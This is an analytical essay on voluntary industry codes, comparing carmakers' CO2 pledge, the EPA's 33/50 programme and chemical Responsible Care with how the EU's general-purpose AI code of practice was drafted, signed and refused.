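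Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that this kind of partial participation can be stable. In their simplest example, two companies emit 10 units each, and a regulator threatens a tax of $4 a unit unless they cut the total from 20 units to 16. Under the tax, each company would earn $64. If one company makes the whole cut itself, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. The first company may resent the difference, but it still earns $20 more than it would under the tax.

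One company meets the target alone by cutting four units for $16, although the two companies could have met it for $8 in total by cutting two units each. A tougher target also makes the arrangement more fragile. Suppose the regulator wants to reduce the total to 12 units. A company that makes the whole cut alone then earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax needed to reach that total, so it no longer has a reason to cut on the other company's behalf.

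Differences between companies can help a code hold. Lenox found that the companies outside Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, tended to be small or to do little of their business in chemicals. He suggests that large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed because they gained more from the industry's good name, and because the programme would probably have collapsed without them. The few companies that make the most advanced AI models are each more likely to be in Dow's position.

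Free riding is also possible only when other companies' signatures can prevent a law that would bind the companies that don't sign. Meta did not avoid legal obligations under the AI Act by refusing to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, because the Act applies to it either way.

### Codes as clubs

A code can also reward its members directly. Economists use the term club good for a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders, such as a fenced swimming pool. In a code, the benefit is usually reputation. Customers may prefer a member's products, or a court may accept that a company following recognised practices has taken reasonable care. If membership is worth 15 to each company in the five-company example, the net cost of the code falls from 30 to 15. The four signatories then stay even if the probability of the law is only 0.2.

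A membership label is valuable to companies only if outsiders can see who belongs and have reason to think that members follow the rules. Companies that join for the label and ignore the rules make it less valuable to everyone else. Lenox recommends that programmes monitor their members and expel those that don't comply. He reports a comparison of four trade-association programmes in which those with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the more polluting companies. But the threat of expulsion does little to stop free riders, because a company that wants to leave doesn't fear it. Antitrust law also generally prevents members from punishing outsiders by refusing to do business with them.

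Companies may have stayed in Responsible Care for benefits that only members received, or to keep the programme going because it helped the whole industry, including companies outside it. Lenox compared these explanations in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, using ten years of data on the chemical industry, and the evidence fitted the second. As in the five-company example, enough companies stayed to sustain the programme even though outsiders shared the benefit. This doesn't mean that members reduced their pollution, and a later section examines how little they did before outside audits began.

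### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average emissions of their new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include papers from the industry's association, ACEA. These documents show what the companies feared and when they changed their minds.

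EU environment ministers wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 g of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1996 the European Commission asked ACEA, the European carmakers' association, to propose a voluntary commitment. The carmakers were reluctant, and in 1997 they offered 155 g by 2005, a cut of 9.5% from the 1995 level. The Commission rejected this as "business as usual" at best.

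The threat of legislation then became more specific. Ministers set a deadline of March 1998, after which the Commission was to propose a directive, a binding EU law. At a workshop in Strasbourg that February, the Commission presented options that included sales bans and financial penalties for cars with high fuel consumption. It indicated that it would accept nothing weaker than 140 g. The companies worried that the European Parliament would make any directive stricter, and PSA's Brussels office believed Parliament wanted 90 g. On 10 March ACEA offered 140 g. The concession was larger than it looks, because the earlier 155 g offer used an older test and was equivalent to about 169 g on the new one.

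The companies refused while a law seemed distant and agreed when it became more likely and potentially more expensive, which is close to what Segerson and Miceli's model predicts. Japanese and Korean carmakers then had to choose between a similar promise and a directive, and accepted a target of 140 g by 2009. The archives give only the industry's side, and the companies may have overestimated the threat of a law, but their decision to sign depended on their own estimate.

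The threat of legislation was supposed to continue after the signing. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) announced that the Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress. It also set an interim range of 165–170 g/km for 2003. But the Commission could excuse a failure if it was satisfied that ACEA was not responsible for the causes.

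ACEA's members reached the interim range early, with an average of 168.2 g in 2001, according to Commission monitoring data published by EU Monitor. Some of this progress came from a shift to diesel cars, which emitted less than petrol cars, rather than from better engineering. Diesel's share of new cars rose from 31% to almost 41% between 2000 and 2002. Figures from the European Commission (2010) imply that this shift accounted for about a third of the fall in the EU average over those two years.

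Progress then slowed, and the average for ACEA's members fell by only 1.6 g a year between 2000 and 2006. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a binding limit, and the average fell by almost 3 g that year and almost 5 g the next. It was still 153.3 g in 2008, so the members had delivered only about 70% of the cut they promised from the 1995 level of 186.5 g. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the environmental group Transport & Environment, attributed the new fuel-saving models of 2008 partly to the coming law and partly to record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions.

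The design of the pledge helps explain the slow years. The 140 g target applied to ACEA's members as a group, and ACEA gave the Commission only combined figures. Makers of large cars, such as BMW and Daimler-Benz, had wanted combined reporting because individual figures would have made them look bad. The members never divided the target among themselves, partly because EU competition officials considered this illegal and partly because the subject was so divisive. Each company would therefore have shared the benefit of any heavy spending on cleaner engines with all its rivals, and it broke no promise of its own if it did little.

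The punishment was also slow. In April 2009 the EU adopted a law that limited the average for new cars to 130 g, as the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009) records. The law corrected the pledge's main weakness by giving each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and a charge for exceeding it, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation setting emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2008) shows. But the requirement would take effect in stages between 2012 and 2015, so a company that had done too little by 2008 would pay nothing for at least four years.

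Milor relates the case to a 2008 article by the political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert on self-regulation by European industry. Industries adopted codes when threatened with strict regulation, a situation political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". In environmental policy, however, the threat tended to weaken once a code was in place. With the earlier numbers, a company will sign a code costing 30 when a law costing 100 has a probability of 0.5. But if the probability that a breach will lead to that law later falls to 0.2, the company will break the code, even if it is certain to be caught.

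Milor's documents complicate this a little. PSA's Brussels office wrote in 1999 that draft legislation was ready and that the Commission would act quickly if ACEA failed through bad faith. The carmakers also saw that the Commission could carry out such a threat when their 2001 agreement on pedestrian safety became a directive in 2003. They apparently believed that a law would follow if they failed, so delay and the collective target seem to explain their failure better than disbelief in the threat.

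### The 33/50 programme

From 1991 to 1995, the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. No specific law backed the programme. It was named after its goals of cutting releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988.

Falling releases are weak evidence that the 33/50 programme worked. The baseline was three years before the launch, so the totals include cuts companies made before anyone invited them to join. Two of the chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and US law was already phasing them out. Researchers have to estimate what participants would have done without the programme, and they disagree. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) lists work on both sides. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon argued in 1999 that participation reduced pollution,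 and several later studies agreed that such programmes can be effective. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran in 2006, and Vidovic and Neha Khanna in 2007 and 2012, found that 33/50 was ineffective.

Why companies joined is also disputed. Innes and Sam (2008), who consider the programme effective, examined whether companies joined in the hope of fewer inspections. The EPA had described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no leniency and companies that refused would get no extra attention. Companies may not have believed this. A later EPA programme, Performance Track, openly offered members less frequent reporting and more flexible permits.

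If companies did join for this reason, the threat came from laws already in force rather than from a future one. The formula still works if the expected cost of inspections replaces the expected cost of a new law. But such a bargain works only if the laws are enforced, because a company that nobody inspects gains nothing from a promise of fewer inspections. The bargain also makes the programme's effect harder to judge. A member might release less of the 17 listed chemicals while taking less care with others, and a study that counted only the listed ones would overstate the benefit.

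The programme is therefore a much weaker test of the model than the carmakers' pledge. Researchers would first have to agree whether participation changed anything, and then separate the hope of leniency from the other reasons companies joined.

### What the model leaves out

Companies care about more than the law. Lenox notes that protests can delay permits for new plants, and that a bad reputation makes it harder to hire and keep good employees. ACEA's members had similar worries because years of opposing new rules had damaged the association's credibility. A 1999 note argued that only a "fierce willingness" to cooperate on monitoring could restore its image.

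The formula can include such costs. If refusing to sign would cost a company 12 in recruitment problems, a code costing 30 becomes acceptable even when the law's probability is 0.2, because refusal now costs 32. But anyone can add such a number afterwards to explain why a company signed, so the explanation is useful only with separate evidence of the cost, such as resignations or rejected job offers. Reputation can also keep companies out. Lenox describes "loners" that reduce their pollution without joining a programme, and suggests that a small, clean company might have harmed its own image by joining Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier on average.

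The model also assumes that companies have some idea of how likely a law is and what it would cost. In February 1998 Opel, a subsidiary of General Motors, wrote to ACEA that General Motors would prefer an agreement to legislation, but that the political situation was too unclear to risk promising a very low figure. Uncertainty can also make a company more willing to sign, if a code gives it a fixed rule to plan around. ACEA sought this certainty by stating in its commitment that it assumed no further regulation of carbon dioxide as long as its members kept their word.

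Some companies sign because they expect a law and want to influence its form. A model in which companies simply accept or refuse a code leaves out this motive. In 1995 the German car industry promised to cut emissions by 25% over fifteen years. PSA and Renault would have found that percentage hard to match because their cars already emitted less. In 1996 they rushed out their own promise, expressed in grams, without the support of the French environment ministry. They wanted to give the Commission and other governments an alternative to the German formula before EU rules took shape. The 1998 agreement included both a limit in grams and a percentage, and the Commission later used only the grams.

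Finally, the official making the threat may not want to carry it out. Segerson and Miceli assume that the regulator seeks the best result for society. Milor found that the Commission's industry department preferred an agreement partly because it kept the environment department and the Parliament away from car policy. In October 1996 the industry department's head told ACEA that he would reconsider the 120 g target if the industry could show that meeting it was technically impossible. Companies that know an official wants a deal can hold out for a weaker one. ACEA next offered 155 g and did not improve on that until ministers had set a deadline.

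## How the EU's code for general-purpose AI was drafted and signed

The AI Act had already passed when AI developers considered the EU's code for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. The Act's duties applied from 2 August, and developers were choosing only how to show that they met them. The carmakers, by contrast, had promised lower emissions in the hope of avoiding a law.

### Following the code or proving compliance another way

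Article 53 of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a detailed specification from a European standards body). A provider that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, so even a company that rejects the code may have to compare its measures with those in the code. Such a company can also expect more requests for information.

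The Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and to treat a signatory that could not carry out every commitment straight away as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in a note to clients, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company obeys the law.

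In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company weighs the cost of a code against a law that may never pass. With the EU's code, the law is certain and the company chooses between two ways of obeying it. Suppose a developer could meet the Act's duties in its own way for 50, and that explaining its approach to the AI Office and answering extra questions would cost another 15. It would then sign a code that cost up to 65. An election or a lost vote in parliament would not change that limit much, though it would if the code were offered in place of a law. But the drafters can't ask for much more than the developer would do anyway. If the code cost 70, the developer wouldn't sign. Where the Act is vague, the developer will also estimate the cost of its own approach from its own reading of the Act, which is likely to be lenient.

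The figure of 50 assumes that the company expects the EU to enforce the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, explains that the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A company that expected the EU to delay or soften the Act before then had less reason to sign.

Companies could gain little by letting the talks fail, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The EPA had done much the same when negotiations over its farmworker rule broke down. A decision was therefore close to inevitable, which Harter considered a good condition for bargaining.

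### Thirteen experts and about a thousand participants

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, and a separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission (2024). The participants came from companies, universities, campaign groups and rights-holders' organisations. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

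Thirteen experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They published the first draft on 14 November 2024. Participants could comment on the second draft until 15 January 2025 and on the third until 30 March. The Act required a finished code by 2 May, but the final text did not appear until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

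Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change without a vote. Unlike US negotiated rulemaking, the procedure did not call for consensus, which would have been impossible among a thousand people. Not needing consensus probably made the process faster. It took 345 days from the invitation to the final text, compared with a median of 651 days for the negotiated rules in Coglianese's data, although his figure includes a public comment period on a formal proposal.

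The procedure also changed who could block a result. On a US committee, an environmental group can withhold its consent just as a company can. In the EU process, nobody could stop a draft, but a company could decline to sign the final text. Campaigners and authors had no such power because they had nothing to sign. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, quotes an anonymous civil society participant who thought the code would be "a joke" without the companies and said the drafters therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared that the text would become weaker without them.

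### Discrimination and copyright in successive drafts

Two of the most disputed provisions concerned the risks that companies must assess and their use of copyrighted work. The table shows how each provision changed after the second draft.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that companies must always assess |
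| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | A commitment to reduce the risk |

The second draft divided risks into those that companies had to assess and those they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to move to the optional group, and the third draft moved it there. Companies now had to examine a risk in that group only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

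The companies had a legal reason, as well as a self-interested one, to argue that discrimination is not a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk partly as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the definition also covers serious effects on fundamental rights, which gave the campaigners a legal argument for their side.

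The final text names four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on those rights.

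Copyright caused more resistance. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter because it concerned how companies collect the data their models depend on. Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making developers show they had complied. Authors often can't tell whether a company trained a model on their books, so the European Writers Council wanted developers to list every title. The council's honorary president argued that without such a list, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether a company had respected their refusal to allow training.

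IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) lists the five measures in the final copyright chapter. A signatory must keep a copyright policy, copy only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, respect owners' reservations of their rights, reduce the risk of infringing output, and accept complaints. Andrews adds that signatories may not bypass paywalls and that their crawlers must avoid known piracy sites, which the EU will list. Rights-holders therefore got fairly concrete rules about crawling, but not the list of titles or the checks on ready-made data.

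Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, attributes these changes to lobbying. It relied on leaked papers and on interviews, several of them anonymous. The papers show that the companies coordinated their demands and that the third draft met several of them, but not why the chairs agreed. The chairs may have found the legal arguments convincing, or judged that fewer companies would sign if the stricter wording stayed. The chairs said publicly that in the second draft they had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding detail and making the demands proportionate, for example to the size of the provider, according to the European Commission.

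### Complaints from campaigners, companies and lawmakers

Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission justified this by calling the providers the "main addressees" of the code. It said it would make the discussions transparent, for instance by giving minutes to all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any. The reported list for these workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total.

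The other 350 or so organisations had less opportunity to argue. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one separate workshop, after the third draft, and van der Geest said that officials told them only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. They did at the meetings, but the chairs also met developers in private, so attendance is a poor measure of influence.

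Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting ended. After the code was published, Benifei and several other MEPs objected that late changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risks. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, but that nobody had consulted Parliament about the changes.

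Campaigners also questioned the impartiality of the consultants who supported the AI Office. *Coded for Privileged Access* found that Wavestone, the lead firm, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award. The research institute CEPS, another member of the consortium, had large technology companies among its paying members. The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, so a bias could have affected what the chairs read. But the investigation found no example of this, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management consulted for it, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

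The companies' main objection was that the text went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code. Even after the final changes, the trade association CCIA Europe found the code too prescriptive. It accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse. However, the code was officially described as a guide to existing obligations "without creating new ones", in words quoted in a client note by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that AI stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs".

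The code may require less than the Act in one place and more in another. An MEP complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, while the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain this position. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the code by an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code "general validity" across the EU.

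### What signatories promise

The transparency chapter mostly requires providers to fill in a standard form about each model and keep it up to date. The AI Office or a national authority can see the information meant for it only on request, and must state the legal basis for the request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest, with ten commitments. A company must first write a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risks. For each model the chapter covers, the company must then identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must take measures to make the model safer and protect it from theft, and report to the AI Office on what it has done. The remaining commitments cover responsibility for risks within the company, reports of serious incidents, and record-keeping.

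The framework has to include the company's criteria for accepting a risk and its estimates of when its models might pass the highest risk tiers. This resembles the Seoul commitments, under which companies set their own thresholds, except that a regulator receives the framework and can question it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the code leaves providers considerable discretion over how they meet their obligations. The chapter also states that signatories accept a "purposive interpretation" focused on assessing and reducing systemic risk. This should make it harder for a company to defend a reading that fits the wording but defeats its purpose, though it does not give auditors a passing score to apply.

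The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) judged the transparency and safety chapters easy to comply with. If so, the copyright chapter was the most likely to discourage companies from signing.

### Who signed and who refused

According to the European Commission, the number of signatories had grown from about 26 to 28 by April 2026, but it fell to 21 by September. The April and September counts exclude xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Between those months, eight names disappeared from the list, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, and one was added. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's page does not explain the departures. None of the eight was a leading developer, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still listed.

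Google signed the code but worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs. It also said that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "over-reach". Because the code allows companies to sign by chapter, xAI could accept the safety and security chapter without the copyright provisions.

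Meta declined to sign any chapter. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). In the full statement, which Mondaq reproduces, he also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. He did not name any measure that went too far, so outsiders cannot check the claim against the text. Meta may have objected to the law as much as to the code. Its chief lobbyist had said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, but Meta did not sign even after the third draft changed the code significantly.

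No major Chinese developer has signed. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others, were still absent in September 2026. The Act still applies to these developers if they offer their models in the EU. They may have less to gain from signing because several of them release models openly. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from its documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and certain other information and the model poses no systemic risk. The exemption does not cover the copyright duties, and it gives developers of systemic-risk models no reason to stay out, since those models do not qualify.

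### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that have signed the code can join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Most have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Members discuss how to apply the commitments, comment on draft guidance and share research. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year. It publishes a list of members and short summaries that leave out commercially confidential matters. A similar body already existed for the EU's code on disinformation.

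The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could help companies assess systemic risks after release. Members also considered how crawlers should treat copyright owners' reservations of rights.

Such meetings matter because the drafters left many judgements open. In practice, a phrase such as "reasonable efforts" will mean whatever the AI Office accepts, and the companies now have regular chances to influence what it accepts. The Taskforce may hear outside groups, but they are not members. This repeats the imbalance of the provider workshops and carries the risk of capture that Barth and colleagues described. But the Taskforce cannot rewrite the code, and the AI Office must hold public consultations on guidance. If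 the Commission updates the code, each company decides again whether to sign, so some might not sign a stricter version.

### Why so many organisations signed the marking code

The EU's code on marking AI-generated content has attracted far more signatories, 266 by 18 November 2026 according to the European Commission. Independent chairs again led the drafting, this time with two working groups. Drafting began in November 2025 and took about seven months. The code has one section on developers' machine-readable marks and another on the labels used by deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems professionally. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

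Much of the difference in numbers comes from this wider scope. Only 103 organisations have signed the developers' section, while 219 have signed the deployers' section and 56 have signed both. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann count as separate signatories, as do seven of Universal Media. The developers' section is also open to makers of watermarking and detection tools, who have no duty under the Act to mark anything but may welcome the publicity.

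The marking code has been no more popular than the earlier code among companies that make general-purpose models. Of the 21 companies on the earlier code's September list, ten had signed the developers' section of the marking code by November. Amazon, IBM and xAI had not. Meta and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo had signed it, but Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had signed neither code.

Signing does offer an advantage that the earlier code could not. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, but national authorities share the supervision of marking and labelling. According to the European Commission, different authorities will individually assess the methods of an organisation that doesn't sign, while signatories can rely on the same measures everywhere. For a company that publishes in twenty countries, the cost of explaining its own approach could be much higher than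 the 15 in the earlier example.

The timing also differed. Fines were a year away when companies considered the general-purpose code, whereas the marking duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, six days after the deadline for joining the first list. However, developers of existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Companies took little risk by signing early, because their signatures counted only if the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, as the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains.

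The commitments may also have required little new work from some signatories. OpenAI, for instance, already attached information about origin to its content and embedded invisible watermarks in it. An advertising agency that signs the deployers' section promises to label deepfakes, which the Act already requires. The marking code also avoids the dispute over training data that made the copyright chapter so contentious, which may be why Meta signed it after refusing to sign the general-purpose code.

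## Self-reporting and outside audits in the chemical industry

Researchers can more easily investigate whether a code makes its signatories do more than they otherwise would by looking at the US chemical industry than by looking at the signatories of the EU's marking code. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on members' own reports from 1989 until outside audits became compulsory in 2005, so researchers have been able to study it under both arrangements.

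### A programme to repair a reputation

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 hurt an industry that was already losing public trust. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant. Canadian producers started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, quotes an executive who recalled that the big companies had realised they could not "advertise their way out of it".

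The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. Every member had to adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering plant safety, pollution, transport, and relations with neighbours and customers.

The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but let them set their own targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process, giving up a particular solvent, or using less paper in its offices. The association told companies in a publication to move "at the pace that's right for them".

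Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, companies at first had no deadline for adopting the practices, and only a consultant who added up the figures saw individual results. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place. It also began giving one of its committees the names of companies that were falling behind, so that board members and staff could urge them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association never expelled anyone. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose.

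From the mid-1990s, members could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team interviewed staff, walked around the plant and talked to neighbours. It checked that the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had completed a review by July 2000.

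### How a shared label can protect careless companies

Supporters of Responsible Care thought it could work without penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where companies could learn from one another and chief executives whose companies had fallen behind might be embarrassed in front of their peers. Over time, managers might come to see their neighbours' safety as part of their job.

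King and Lenox describe a danger they call a "smoke screen". Without a shared programme, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. If all the companies adopt the same programme and nobody checks what they do, outsiders lose that information.

Suppose a careful company spends 30 a year on cleaner production and gains 40 in goodwill because customers and neighbours can see that it is cleaner than its rivals. It then joins a programme in which half the members are careless. If outsiders can't tell the members apart, they may give each one average goodwill, worth 20. The careful company now loses 10 a year, while a careless member gains 20 without spending anything. The careful company therefore has a reason to cut its spending, and other careless companies have a reason to join.

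### Pollution at members' plants

To test these accounts, King and Lenox used public emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Because some toxic chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to chemicals that US law requires companies to report in smaller spills. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

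On this measure, members improved more slowly than other companies after 1990. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual spread in companies' yearly changes, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. An effect is hard to detect this way because only companies that joined or left later provide evidence of it, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox describe the evidence for slower improvement as weak, but they are more confident that members did not improve faster.

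They also compared the pace of improvement before and after the programme began. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 among companies outside the programme, but by only about two among members. One possible reason is that public attention shifted to the companies that hadn't joined. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total could have mistaken Responsible Care for a success.

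Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instruments included the characteristics of a company's other plants and whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The estimated increase in pollution intensity, which adjusts for production, was 15.1%, so higher production doesn't explain the result.

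The exact figure depends on the instruments, and companies that had joined a lobbying association before 1989 may have differed from others in ways that also affected their later emissions. But two research teams using different methods found that members did worse than outsiders or no better.

### The same programme and accidents

The results for accidents are much more favourable. In a companion study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 2,963 plants over the same years. This time their instrument was the pressure that regulators put on companies over pollution, which they argued made companies more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. On these figures, the same plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 a year if their owners had not joined.

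They also tried matching, which compares members' plants with outside plants that seemed equally likely to be in the programme, based on their recorded characteristics. By that method, membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 15% if the baseline was the same. Even that would have saved about $180 million a year.

Matching cannot correct for differences missing from the records, such as how seriously managers take safety. The instrument is misleading if companies respond to pressure over pollution by replacing old equipment, because new equipment may also prevent accidents. The instrument's estimates are also hard to reconcile. For accidents that involved process safety or violations of the Responsible Care codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction for all accidents. Both estimates can be right only if other accidents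 increased or the two calculations covered different plants or years. Membership therefore probably reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is much less clear.

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not pollution because the two harm different people. An explosion wrecks the company's equipment, injures its staff and halts production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Suppose a safety valve costs 30 and saves the company 50 in accidents. A company that hears about the valve at a Responsible Care workshop will buy it. A filter that also costs 30 may prevent 80 in harm to neighbours but save the company only 5. The company won't buy the filter just because it hears about it, and may even drop an existing plan to install one if membership has reduced public pressure.

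King and Lenox make part of this argument by comparing the chemical industry with a fishing community. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own future catch. Pollution harms chemical companies mainly by damaging their shared reputation, which their association can also protect with publicity.

This explanation is an interpretation that neither the accident study nor the pollution study tested directly. The contrast may come partly from differences in reporting. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make members appear to pollute more, while an explosion is harder to leave unreported.

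Nash summarises interviews at 16 mid-sized companies, which also suggest that the programme changed some activities more than others. All 16 had started to audit the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short. Nearly all were also doing more to involve employees in community relations. Inside the plants, however, some managers described a new way of thinking, while others had only written down what they already did.

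### Compulsory certification

Gunningham argued in 1994 that Responsible Care needed government involvement and outside oversight. By the end of the decade, members' customers also wanted better evidence. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need to be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. The association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford remained sceptical of its reviews.

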